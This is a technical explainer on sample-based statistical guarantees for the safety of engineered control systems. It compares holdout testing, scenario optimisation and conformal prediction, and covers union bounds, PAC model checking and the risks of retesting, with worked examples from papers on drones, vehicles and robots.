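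| Runs to build the region | Fresh runs | Failure bound, oscillator | Failure bound, drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 0.214 | 0.187 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 0.874 | 0.874 |

A region built from only ten runs is too small, so many fresh runs end outside it. When all but ten runs are used to build the region, the region is good, but even if all ten remaining runs end inside it, the bound on the failure probability can't be below 0.874 at this confidence. Splits near the middle did best.

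Dietrich and colleagues compared these bounds with wait-and-judge, which uses all 3,000 runs to build the region and then counts how many of them determined its shape. It gave bounds of 0.035 for the oscillator and 0.051 for the drone, about 1.9 and 2.7 times the best holdout bounds. It took 22 minutes and 5.5 hours, compared with less than a minute for holdout, because it has to solve the optimisation again with each run left out in turn. Picking the best holdout split after seeing all the bounds raises the chance of a false bound, but with nine splits and δ = 10⁻⁹, that chance is still at most nine in a billion.

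Test runs no longer provide an independent check once the developer changes the design in response to them. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, handled this by drawing a new batch after every change. A neural network first marks the starting states from which a vehicle should stay safe. Their algorithm draws 75,683 states from the marked region and simulates each one. If any simulation fails, the algorithm shrinks the region to exclude the failures and draws another batch. It stops at the first batch with no failures, usually within three or four rounds.

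Their theorem says that if the algorithm stops this way, the region is good with probability at least 1 − δ. This wording has the same flaw as the theorem about policies that return no counterexample, because it describes regions that have already passed. The procedure is still sound in practice. A region with a failure probability above 0.001 passes one batch with probability below 10⁻³², so even a million rounds would leave a negligible chance of a false pass. The batches were larger than necessary, since the zero-failure formula requires only 36,823 states for ε = 0.001 and Lin and Bansal's δ of 10⁻¹⁶.

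Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a similar loop while a simulated racing drone is flying. They treat the earlier rounds as construction and only the last, clean batch as verification, and leave a guarantee for the whole process to future work. With at most m rounds of n fresh runs each, the chance that a bad region ever passes is at most m(1 − ε)^n. The designer can fix m in advance and choose n to make this smaller than δ.

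### Scenario optimisation: one data set for both jobs

Scenario optimisation uses the same samples to build and certify a design. The designer describes the design with d adjustable numbers, called decision variables, and draws n random scenarios. A computer then finds the best design, by a chosen measure, among those that work in all n scenarios. For the drone, the designer could look for the smallest circle that contains every recorded endpoint. The decision variables would be the circle's radius and the two coordinates of its centre, so d = 3.

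The theorem requires independent scenarios, a unique best design and constraints that are convex in the decision variables. Convex means that if two designs both work in a scenario, every design on the straight line between them works too. Under these conditions, the chance that the resulting design has a failure probability above ε is at most

Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i).

The designer picks n large enough to make this sum at most δ.

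The number of variables matters because at most d scenarios determine the best design. The smallest circle touches two or three endpoints, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The others therefore act almost as test runs for the circle. They are slightly weaker evidence than real test runs because the endpoints that determine the circle are known only once all the endpoints have been collected, and the theorem accounts for this. With a separate tiny circle around each endpoint, every endpoint helps shape the region and none is left to test it.

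With one decision variable, the sum has a single term and the condition becomes

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ,

which is the zero-failure formula. An engineer who sets one threshold at the worst of n readings can therefore calculate the bound from those same readings. Wilks's tolerance limits, such as the largest of 59 measurements, are an early case.

With more variables, the sum is the same as for a fixed system tested with d − 1 failures allowed. The smallest circle therefore needs as many scenarios as a plan that allows two failures, which is 8,403 instead of 4,603 for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. The next table is for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Its last column uses a simpler formula, n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), which Smith and colleagues and many other engineers use. This formula is safe but requires many more samples.

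| Decision variables | Scenarios, exact condition | Scenarios, simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 800 |
| 2 | 473 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 628 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 913 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1,568 | 2,600 |

The method suits designs with few variables. With 1,000 variables, a 1% bound would take more than 100,000 scenarios. A neural network usually has far more variables than that, and its constraints are rarely convex. A designer can still train the network on other data and then use scenario optimisation to set one threshold on its output.

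#### Discarding outliers

A single extreme scenario can make the whole design expensive. The designer may therefore discard r scenarios and find the best design for the rest. The condition becomes

C(r + d − 1, r) × Σ (from i = 0 to r + d − 1) C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i) ≤ δ.

The designer may choose which scenarios to discard after seeing them, but must fix their number, r, beforehand. With one decision variable, the leading factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for testing a fixed system with r failures allowed.

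*On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) removes the factor for designs with more variables, provided that the designer discards scenarios in steps, each time removing exactly the d scenarios that hold the current solution in place and then solving the problem again. With two variables, two discards, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this lowers the number of scenarios needed from about 11,500 to about 10,000.

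### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a region, with few assumptions about how the predictor works. A drone's software might predict one landing point, and the region would be a circle around it. The method has four steps:

1. Use earlier data to build the predictor and a score that measures how badly a run disagrees with it, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual landing point.
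2. Choose a miss rate α.
3. Draw n new calibration runs, compute their scores and sort them. The threshold q is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new prediction, the region contains every outcome whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest distance. If that distance is 4 metres, the region is a circle of that radius around the predicted landing point. If the required rank is higher than the number of runs, there is no such distance, and the region has to contain every possible outcome.

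The probability that the next run falls outside the region is at most α. This holds because the calibration scores and the next score all come from the same distribution, so by symmetry the next score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that the probability averages over both the calibration runs and the next run.

### Why 99 runs and 299 runs both give 1%

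With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 99th smallest score, which is the worst one. The next run has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring worse than all 99, so the marginal guarantee is 99%.

A user who keeps this threshold has one particular region, with its own failure probability p. This probability exceeds 1% exactly when all 99 calibration scores lie below the score that 1% of all runs exceed. That happens in 0.99^99, or about 37%, of calibration draws, even though the calibration meets its 99% guarantee.

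Scholz warned against using the marginal estimate, 1/(n + 1), as an upper bound. Claiming with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1% requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, or at least 299 calibration runs.

#### The distribution behind both numbers

The failure probability p varies from one calibration to the next with a known distribution. For each calibration score, there is some chance that a new run would score worse. If scores never tie, these chances are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When the threshold is the worst of the n calibration scores, p is the smallest of the n chances, so it exceeds x with probability (1 − x)^n and has an average of 1/(n + 1).

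More generally, suppose r calibration scores lie above the threshold. Then p is the (r + 1)th smallest of n evenly spread numbers, and statisticians call its distribution a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r. Two formulas follow:

- The average of p is (r + 1)/(n + 1), which is the marginal guarantee.
- The chance that p exceeds ε is Σ (from i = 0 to r) C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i), which is the error δ of the two-level guarantee.

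The second formula holds because p exceeds ε exactly when at most r of the n numbers fall below ε. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved this two-level form for split conformal prediction. Statisticians call it training-conditional coverage because it describes the region that a particular data set produced. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), tied scores can only make the region cover more than the Beta distribution predicts, so the bound still holds.

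| Calibration runs | Scores above the threshold | Average of p | Chance that p exceeds 1% | Failure bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 1% | 37% | 2.98% |
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 5% | 1.00% |
| 999 | 9 | 1% | 46% | 1.57% |
| 999 | 4 | 0.5% | 3% | 0.91% |

More calibration runs do not turn a marginal guarantee into a two-level one, as the third row shows. With 999 runs and α still at 1%, p stays closer to 1%, but it is above 1% in almost half of all calibrations. This share approaches 50% as n grows.

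### From the marginal to the two-level form

To get a two-level guarantee, the user runs the same method with a smaller miss rate. Before looking at any score, they find the largest r for which the sum above is at most δ, and then set α = (r + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 calibration runs, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the largest r is 4, so α is 0.005 and the threshold is the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th. The user can then claim a failure probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence, and the marginal guarantee improves to 99.5%. If the sum exceeds δ even at r = 0, as it does with 99 runs, the user needs more runs or a weaker claim.

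Vovk also gives a simpler rule based on Hoeffding's inequality. It lowers the miss rate by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), but it needs many more calibration runs than necessary when ε is small. For ε = 1% at 95% confidence, it needs at least 14,979 runs to return a region smaller than the whole space, about 50 times as many as the exact condition.

The conversion works because split conformal prediction keeps the calibration runs separate from the training data. Other versions, such as full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, use all the data for both training and calibration. They also have marginal guarantees, but *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that their two-level guarantees require assuming algorithmic stability, meaning that small changes in the training data barely change the predictor.

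The word "conditional" can also mislead readers into thinking that the guarantee holds for every kind of input. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. If the two groups are equally common, a two-level claim that the overall error is at most 5% would be true, but the error for men would be twice that. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this, but it requires enough runs from each. Vovk also proves that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input when inputs vary continuously.

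### When the marginal guarantee is enough

A marginal guarantee suits people whose losses average out over many calibrations. If a laboratory recalibrates an instrument every morning with 99 new runs and uses it once a day, about 1% of its measurements will fall outside the region over the years. A marginal guarantee also suits a company that calibrates each of 10,000 devices separately and only cares about the total number of failures.

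O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove that the average failure probability over calibrations equals the chance that the next run fails. Before calibration, someone who needs a single failure probability for one future run can therefore use the marginal figure without stating a prior.

A guarantee averaged over calibrations is the wrong one for someone who calibrates once and keeps the result. If a manufacturer sets a threshold from 99 runs and ships it in every device, the expected number of failures over a million uses is 10,000 when averaged over possible calibrations, but in 5% of calibrations it is more than 29,800. If 10,000 devices are instead calibrated separately, each owner has the same problem on a smaller scale, since about 500 of the devices fail more than 2.98% of the time.

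Squaring the marginal failure probability understates the chance of two failures in a row, as it did with the assessor's single number, because both runs share the same unknown failure probability p. With 99 calibration runs, the marginal probability is 1%, and squaring it gives 1 in 10,000. The correct chance that the next two runs both fail is the average of p², which is 2/(100 × 101), or almost 2 in 10,000.

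### How the three methods compare

Split conformal prediction and scenario optimisation do the same calculation when there is only one threshold to set. Both discard the r highest scores and put the threshold at the highest remaining one. O'Sullivan and colleagues showed that, for one variable, the scenario theorem is exact and gives the same Beta distribution as conformal prediction. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) explains a practical difference: most conformal methods need one data set to shape the region and another to calibrate it, whereas scenario optimisation can use one data set for both.

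*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares all three methods in theory and on the Duffing oscillator. One of its theorems gives values of ε and the sample size for which conformal prediction and scenario optimisation return identical regions with the same two-level guarantee. The theorem uses ε both as the marginal miss rate and as the two-level failure bound, which makes its solution useless. With 1,500 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, its formula gives ε = 0.000016, which is less than 1/1,501, so the conformal region has to contain everything. The two regions can coincide in useful cases, but only if the user sets the conformal miss rate below the failure bound.

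For the experiments, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak first fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulated endpoints. They then used new samples to adjust its size, with a miss rate of 5% and δ = 10⁻⁹:

- With 72,347 new samples, the two methods gave almost the same ellipse. Scenario optimisation discarded 3,231 samples.
- With 1,047 new samples, scenario optimisation discarded only 6 and reduced the ellipse's area by 0.2. Conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2.

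The two methods gave different guarantees, although the paper attributes the second result to conformal prediction needing more data. Scenario optimisation guaranteed a failure probability of at most 5%, with a one in a billion chance of error. The conformal run with 1,047 samples was only meant to keep the failure probability within 5 percentage points of 5%, so it could be as high as 10%. Its threshold left 51 samples outside the region, and such a region has about a 46% chance of failing more than 5% of the time. Under the same two-level guarantee as scenario optimisation, the exact condition would have allowed the conformal method to leave 15 samples outside. A one-variable scenario program can discard the same 15 and return the same ellipse. The experiment discarded only 6 because it used a simpler, more cautious formula.

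Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak recommend holdout for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation for building the region and its guarantee together. Both recommendations follow from how the methods work. They also recommend conformal prediction for improving a poor region when a marginal guarantee is enough. For a two-level guarantee they prefer a one-variable scenario program, which they say needs fewer samples than conformal prediction, but that advantage disappears when both methods have to support the same claim.

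### The error rate that came from the data

The 2026 comparison also objects to a step in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023). In one example, a neural network marked the starting positions from which three cars could avoid colliding. Lin and Bansal drew 3,684,118 positions from the marked region, simulated each one and found 731 unsafe. They set the conformal miss rate to (731 + 1)/(3,684,118 + 1) and concluded, with 90% confidence, that at least 99.979% of the region was safe. They presented scenario optimisation and conformal prediction as two routes to this result, and claimed to be the first to prove that split conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation in general.

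Dietrich and colleagues object that the conformal guarantee holds only for a miss rate chosen before the data are collected. A miss rate calculated from the number of failures is random because that number is random. O'Sullivan and colleagues make the same objection to the scenario version, in which Lin and Bansal chose how many samples to discard after seeing which ones failed.

One way to repair the argument is to make the conformal guarantee hold for every possible number of failures. With n runs, there are n + 1 possibilities, from 0 to n. If each is allowed an error of δ/(n + 1), the total error is at most δ by the union bound, so the guarantee covers whichever number is observed. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak measured how much this loosens the bound in 50 trials on the oscillator with δ = 10⁻⁹. With 1,500 runs, the average failure bound was 0.0280, compared with 0.0226 for holdout.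 With 15,000 runs, it was 0.0084, compared with 0.0073.

The correction raises the bound by a larger proportion when δ is larger. For 2 failures in 5,000 runs at 99% confidence, it raises the bound from 0.00168 to about 0.0037. In the three-car example, it would raise the unsafe share from 0.0208% to about 0.0241%.

Whether Lin and Bansal's result needs this correction depends on which region it describes. If the network marked the region before the 3,684,118 samples were drawn, the region is fixed, and their final formula is the exact binomial bound, which already allows for a random number of failures. The 99.979% is then correct, although the conformal argument does not prove it.

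The correction matters if the tester uses the data to redraw the region, for example by moving its boundary to the worst score among the safe runs. Suppose δ is 5%, there are many runs, and the original region fails about three times per campaign on average. The bound for the redrawn region can then be false in several ways:

- No run fails, and the bound for zero failures is false (5% of campaigns).
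- One run fails, and the bound for one failure is false (2.6%).
- Two or more runs fail, and the corresponding bound is false (1.1%).

The total is 8.7%, above the promised 5%. A tester who wants to redraw the region has to fix the number of discarded scores in advance, accept the more conservative result of a union bound, or test the new region on fresh runs.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that conformal prediction is unsuitable for bounding a failure probability. In their example, the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run, so the region can only be "safe outcomes" or "all outcomes". With two calibration runs and one allowed outside the region, the region is "all outcomes" only when both runs fail. With these settings, the conformal theorem guarantees, for example, that the region contains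 at least 10% of future runs, with 81% confidence.

Suppose the system actually fails 95% of the time. In 90% of cases, both calibration runs fail and the method returns the region "all outcomes", which trivially contains the next run. In the other 10%, it returns "safe outcomes", which contains only 5% of future runs. The theorem holds only because the method usually returns an uninformative region. A tester who sees one failure and one success cannot conclude with 81% confidence that this system fails at most 90% of the time. Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial confidence intervals instead.

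They are right about estimates, but the conformal method works as a pass-or-fail test if the tester fixes the number of allowed failures in advance. A region of "all outcomes" then means the tester issues no certificate. In the example, the probability of a false certificate is about 10%, which is within the theorem's limit of 19%. This is the same as the test of a fixed system with one failure allowed.

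## Combining estimates, components and versions

Engineers often have to combine many test results into one claim. A system has several parts, a learned model contains thousands of estimated probabilities, and a team may test twenty versions before releasing one. Two sums cover most of these cases. The probability that a run fails is at most the sum of the bounds on each way it can fail. When several statistical statements must all be true, the probability that the procedure gets at least one wrong is at most the sum of its error probabilities for each. Multiplying probabilities instead of adding them requires independence, which the tester has to establish.

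### Ten components

Suppose a system has ten components and fails only if at least one of them fails. If testers have certified each component with a failure bound of 0.0001 and an error of 0.001, the system has a failure bound of 0.001 with an error of 0.01, or 99% confidence.

The proof applies the union bound once to the next run and once to the test campaigns:

1. Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the true failure probabilities of the components. Whenever the system fails, some component fails, so the system's failure probability is at most p₁ + … + p₁₀.
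2. Each component's bound is false with probability at most 0.001. The chance that at least one of the ten is false is therefore at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01.
3. If all ten are true, every component fails with probability at most 0.0001, and the sum in step 1 is at most 0.001.

Neither sum requires independence, so the result holds even if a power cut can stop several components at once or the testers used the same random inputs in all ten campaigns. It does require that the system fail only through its components. If faults in the connections between them can also cause failure, both sums need an eleventh term.

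Independence would barely improve these figures. The failure bound would drop from 0.001 to 0.0009996, and the confidence would rise from 99% to 99.004%.

Independence matters far more when a system has a backup. Suppose a plant has two shutdown channels, each certified at 0.001 with 99% confidence, and stays on in an emergency only if both fail. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million, but this assumes that the channels fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, they may fail in the same emergencies, and the chance that both fail can be as high as 0.001. Testing the channels in separate, independent campaigns doesn't change this, because the tester controls how the test cases are drawn but not which emergencies defeat both channels.

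Independent campaigns do allow a better calculation than adding separate bounds. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, use a formula for components that have passed all their tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system's failure probability is at most

ln(1/δ)/N,

where N is the smallest total number of tests on any group of components whose joint failure brings the system down. If any single failure is enough, N is the number of tests on the least-tested component. Ten components with 4,606 clean tests each therefore support a system bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence. Certifying each one separately at 0.0001 with an error of 0.001 takes 69,075 clean tests per component, 15 times as many.

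The saving arises because the chance that all ten campaigns come out clean is at most e^(−n(p₁ + … + p₁₀)), where n is the number of tests per component. This limit depends only on the sum of the failure probabilities, the quantity the system bound has to limit. Adding ten separate bounds also allows for every component being as unreliable as its own bound permits, which would require all ten campaigns to come out clean by luck.

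For the two shutdown channels, the smallest such group is both channels together. If each passes 4,603 tests, N is 9,206 and the bound is 0.0005. This is half the bound for one channel alone and 500 times the result of squaring that single-channel bound, but it requires no assumption about shared faults.

The formula can also be used to decide how to divide a fixed number of tests among components. Bishop and Povyakalo find the best division of 20,000 tests for a five-component system. A component whose failure alone makes the system fail gets 8,000 tests, three others get 4,000 each, and the fifth gets none because it matters only when two of the others have also failed. This plan supports a bound of 0.00037 on the system's failure probability at 95% confidence. If any component test fails, the formula no longer applies, and the testers have to add separate bounds or test the whole system.

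Testers who can run the whole system can often avoid adding separate bounds by counting a run as failed if it breaks any requirement. Curcio and colleagues do this for their robot controllers, counting a scenario as a failure if the controller breaks a safety constraint or earns less than the promised reward. One test campaign therefore covers both requirements with one ε and one δ.

### Learned models with choices and chance

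A Markov decision process is a model of a system in which somebody makes choices and chance decides the outcomes. In each state, a controller picks an action, and the action leads to one of several next states with certain probabilities. A rule for picking actions is called a policy. Engineers use such models to find the policy with the highest probability of reaching a goal safely. If they don't know the transition probabilities, they can estimate them from samples and still get a guarantee:

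1. For every action in every state, sample the outcome many times.
2. Divide δ equally among the transitions, and compute an interval for each transition probability at its share.
3. Find the best policy on the assumption that nature always picks the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. Repeat with the most favourable ones.
4. Report the two results as limits on the best achievable probability of success.

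The interval for each transition is wrong with probability at most its share of δ. By the union bound, all the intervals are right with probability at least 1 − δ, and in that case the true model is one of those that step 3 allowed for. This is the basic form of PAC model checking.

As an example, suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor or a longer route in two stages. In 10,000 trials of each, it got through the corridor 9,500 times, the first stage 9,900 times and the second stage 9,800 times. Otherwise it got stuck. That makes six transitions, so with δ = 0.01 each gets a share of about 0.0017, and Hoeffding's two-sided formula gives a margin of

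√(ln(2/0.0017) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.019.

| Route | Estimated success | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.950 | 0.931 | 0.969 |
| Long route | 0.970 | 0.933 | 0.999 |

With 99% confidence, the best policy succeeds with a probability between 0.933 and 0.999. The data don't show which route is better, because the ranges overlap, but an engineer who picks the long route can claim a success probability of at least 0.933 for it.

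The engineer can choose a policy after seeing the data without using any more δ. If all the intervals contain the true values, the resulting bounds are correct for every policy, including the one chosen. Testing each policy separately would be infeasible in a larger model, since 300 states with two actions each allow 2^300 policies.

Small errors in transition probabilities build up along a path, so even precise estimates of them can give an imprecise answer. If a machine fails at each step with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.0015, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is anywhere from 22% to 61%.

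In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues apply the method to systems that move continuously, such as a drone. They divide the space into regions, treat each region as a state and use sampled wind disturbances to compute the intervals. They know that the drone's mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg but not how likely each value is, so they require the controller to work for every mass in that range. This makes the intervals wider but uses none of δ.

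### What it costs to divide delta

Dividing δ equally among 1,000 transitions increases the number of samples only modestly, because that number depends on each share only through its logarithm. In Hoeffding's two-sided formula, the logarithm is ln(2/δ), which is 5.3 for δ = 0.01 and 12.2 for a share of 0.00001. Each action therefore needs about 2.3 times as many samples as it would if it were the only one. The factor is 2.9 with δ = 0.05, and 3.6 with a million transitions and δ = 0.01. The same samples are used to estimate all the outcomes of an action, so an action with many possible outcomes needs more samples only because the shares are smaller.

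Meggendorfer and colleagues tested changes to this basic method on standard benchmark models and a Mars rover model. The table shows the factor by which each change reduced the number of samples.

| Change | Average factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson instead of Hoeffding | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| One interval instead of two when an action has two outcomes | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Multiplying confidence levels over independent actions | 1.01 | 1.01 |
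| Merging chains of states | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| Skipping regions where the controller can reach every state for certain | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| All improvements together | 1.75 | 3.09 |

Multiplying the confidence levels is valid here because the samples for different actions are independent, but it saves only about 1%. The combined figure uses the continuity-corrected Wilson interval, which is not quite sound, but Clopper-Pearson saves almost exactly the same amount.

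Three intervals are enough for the delivery robot, because each of its actions has two outcomes. With Clopper-Pearson limits, the short corridor succeeds with probability between about 0.943 and 0.956, and the long route between about 0.963 and 0.977. These intervals don't overlap, so the same 30,000 trials are now enough to show that the long route is better.

Ignoring transitions that can't affect the answer reduces the number of samples the most. For example, if an action is certain to lead to the goal, the other actions in that state need no intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues applied all their improvements to nine verification problems and needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples to match the precision of the basic method. In a model of how devices choose network addresses, they needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. However, some of the matched results were too imprecise to be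 useful. For one wireless network model, the basic method used 2.5 million samples and left an interval 0.91 wide for a probability, and the improved method needed 179,046 samples to match that precision.

### Environments that are themselves uncertain

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) presents a method that combines two kinds of sampling in one guarantee. For example, a drone operator who faces different wind every day can test a policy on a sample of days, but must also estimate the transition probabilities on each of those days by sampling, because their exact values are unknown.

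One study draws 600 environments at random and uses half to learn a policy. In each of the other 300, it simulates up to a million flights, builds intervals for the transition probabilities and calculates a lower limit on the policy's chance of success. Each limit is wrong with probability at most γ = 0.0001. The lowest of the 300 limits becomes the guaranteed performance. The last step bounds the chance that the policy performs below that level in a new environment, with an overall error of 0.01.

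Adding the error probabilities of the 300 limits gives 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03, which exceeds the total allowed, 0.01. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow a few of the limits to be false. Allowing one false limit weakens the bound about as much as one failure in an ordinary test. The chance of two or more false limits is about 0.0004, which leaves nearly all of the 0.01 for the chance that the sampled environments are unrepresentative.

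With 99% confidence, the drone policy has a success probability of at least 0.71 in all but at most 2.7% of environments. In 1,000 new environments, it fell short of that in only 0.3%. Users can get a higher performance guarantee by discarding the worst environments, but this raises the bound on the share of environments where the policy may fall short, to 5.2% with 5 discarded and 7.5% with 10.

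Allowing one false limit lowers the theorem's bound from 2.7% to about 2.2%. Making γ ten times smaller would also lower it. The 300 limits would then use only 0.003 of the error, and the bound would be 1.6% even with no false limit allowed. By Hoeffding's formula, keeping the intervals as narrow as before would take only 10 to 15% more flights per environment.

The guarantee contains three numbers, but a passenger cares only about the chance that a flight on a random day fails. The worst-case formula x + y − xy combines the two failure bounds here too. With x = 0.027 for the bad days and y = 0.29 for a flight on any other day, the combined bound is about 0.31.

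An operator who needs only the total failure probability could fly the finished policy once on each of many new days and apply the exact binomial bound to the results. The two-layer method can also distinguish a policy that fails on every flight on 1% of days from one that fails on 1% of flights every day.

### When nobody knows how many tests there will be

An equal split of δ requires a fixed number of statements. If the number is open, the shares have to shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds δ. A common choice gives test number j the share

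δⱼ = δ × 6/(π²j²),

which works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The first test gets 61% of δ, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%.

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) uses this schedule to check security properties that compare several runs of a system. One example is the chance that an attacker's best single guess at a password succeeds. The program draws guesses, estimates the success rate of each by sampling, and extrapolates to the success rate of the best guess. It keeps drawing until the estimate of the maximum settles, so nobody knows beforehand how many success rates it will estimate. Half of δ covers the extrapolation, and the schedule divides the other half among the guesses. The margins also add, so a total margin of 0.02 allows 0.01 for estimating the success rates and 0.01 for the extrapolation.

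To save computation, the program tests guesses in batches of 100 and applies the schedule to the batches. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 possible passwords, Ahmadian and Torfah report 17,059,000 samples. The formulas give exactly this total for three batches, with 50,891 samples per guess in the first, 57,822 in the second and 61,877 in the third. The third batch gets a ninth of the first batch's share of δ but needs only 22% more samples per guess. The number of samples therefore grows only logarithmically as the share shrinks, not exponentially as Ahmadian and Torfah warn.

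The program estimated the best guess's success rate at 0.188, and the true value was 0.185. The division of δ is sound, but the extrapolation to the maximum relies on an approximation that becomes exact only with unlimited data, so the overall 95% confidence is approximate.

### Guarantees for every time step

Because controllers act step by step, engineers often certify a single step and then apply the result to each step in turn. If the chance of failure at each step is at most ε whatever happened before, the chance of failing within T steps is at most Tε. The slightly lower bound for independent steps, 1 − (1 − ε)^T, also holds when the steps are dependent, because the bound on each step applies after any history.

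If a controller uses the same certificate at every step, the error probability δ does not grow with the number of steps, because a certificate that is true at the first step is still true at the thousandth. If the controller instead recomputes the certificate from new data at each of 1,000 steps, each certificate can have an error probability of only δ/1,000 to keep the total within δ.

The condition "whatever happened before" is hard to meet. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, certify systems whose equations and disturbances are unknown. Their guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, if the procedure accepts the system, then from at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states, the system stays safe for one more step with probability at least 1 − α₂.

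The method ensures that a random safe state, under a random disturbance, has at most an α₁α₂ chance of leaving the safe set. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.01, this bound is 0.0001. At most 1% of states can then have more than a 1% chance of leaving, because otherwise the overall chance would exceed 0.0001. With ten adjustable coefficients in the certificate and δ = 0.01, the scenario-based formula requires 312,104 samples.

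Wu and colleagues write that the guarantee can be applied recursively for step-by-step assurance over long horizons, but it does not by itself bound the chance of failure over a horizon. The share α₁ refers to states drawn uniformly from the safe set, while a running system visits some states far more than others. If the uncertified 1% happens to be the area around a robot's charging dock, a robot that returns to its dock spends much of its time in uncertified states. A bound over the horizon would need a limit on how often the system enters these states, and that depends on the unknown dynamics.

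To show with 99% confidence that a 1,000-step mission has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, an engineer needs 4,603 missions without a failure, or about 4.6 million steps. Testing individual steps requires a bound of one in a million per step, which also takes about 4.6 million steps without a failure. It also requires an argument that the bound holds in every state the mission reaches, which testing whole missions does not.

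### Choosing among versions

Suppose a team tests 20 candidate controllers, each with δ = 0.05, and releases one that passes. If all 20 have failure probabilities just above the bound and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

A simple fix is to test each of the 20 candidates with δ = 0.0025. By the union bound, the chance that any bad candidate passes is then at most 5%, however the team chooses among those that pass and whether or not the candidates face the same scenarios. For ε = 0.001, each candidate needs 5,989 clean runs instead of 2,995, for a total of 119,780.

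The holdout method usually takes fewer runs, because the team picks one candidate first and tests only that one, on 2,995 fresh runs at the full δ. If that candidate fails, the team has used up its δ and needs a new one before it certifies the runner-up.

When options have a natural order, a team can test them in sequence without dividing δ among them. Suppose it wants the highest speed limit at which a vehicle is still safe enough. It can start with the lowest limit, test each limit at the full δ, move up after each pass and stop at the first limit that does not pass. The team can issue a false certificate only if the lowest unsafe limit on its list passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

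Whether δ needs dividing depends on who relies on the results. A laboratory that certifies 20 products for 20 customers can use the full δ for each, since each customer depends on one certificate. Curcio and colleagues tested 25 published robot policies, and δ = 0.01 was enough for a statement about any one of them. To be 99% sure that none of the passing policies was bad, they would have needed δ = 0.0004 for each, which requires 779 scenarios without a failure instead of 459.

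### Retesting and repair

Repeating a failed test on an unchanged system can easily produce a false certificate. If the tester restarts the count after every failure, a system with p = 0.001 will eventually complete 4,603 consecutive clean runs, after about 99,000 runs on average. With p = 0.002, this takes about 5 million runs, which a fast simulator may finish overnight. Testers should count the failures from all attempts or divide δ among the attempts.

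When engineers repair the system after a failure, the new version needs new runs and its own share of δ. The 6/π² schedule suits this case because engineers rarely know how many repairs they will need. The table shows the schedule for ε = 0.001 and a total δ of 0.01.

| Version | Share of δ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0061 | 5,101 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 6,486 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | 8,318 |
| 10 | 0.000061 | 9,704 |
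| 100 | 0.00000061 | 14,307 |

If the engineers could promise to stop after ten versions, an equal split would require 6,905 clean runs for each version. The schedule requires fewer runs than that for the first two versions and more from the third onwards.

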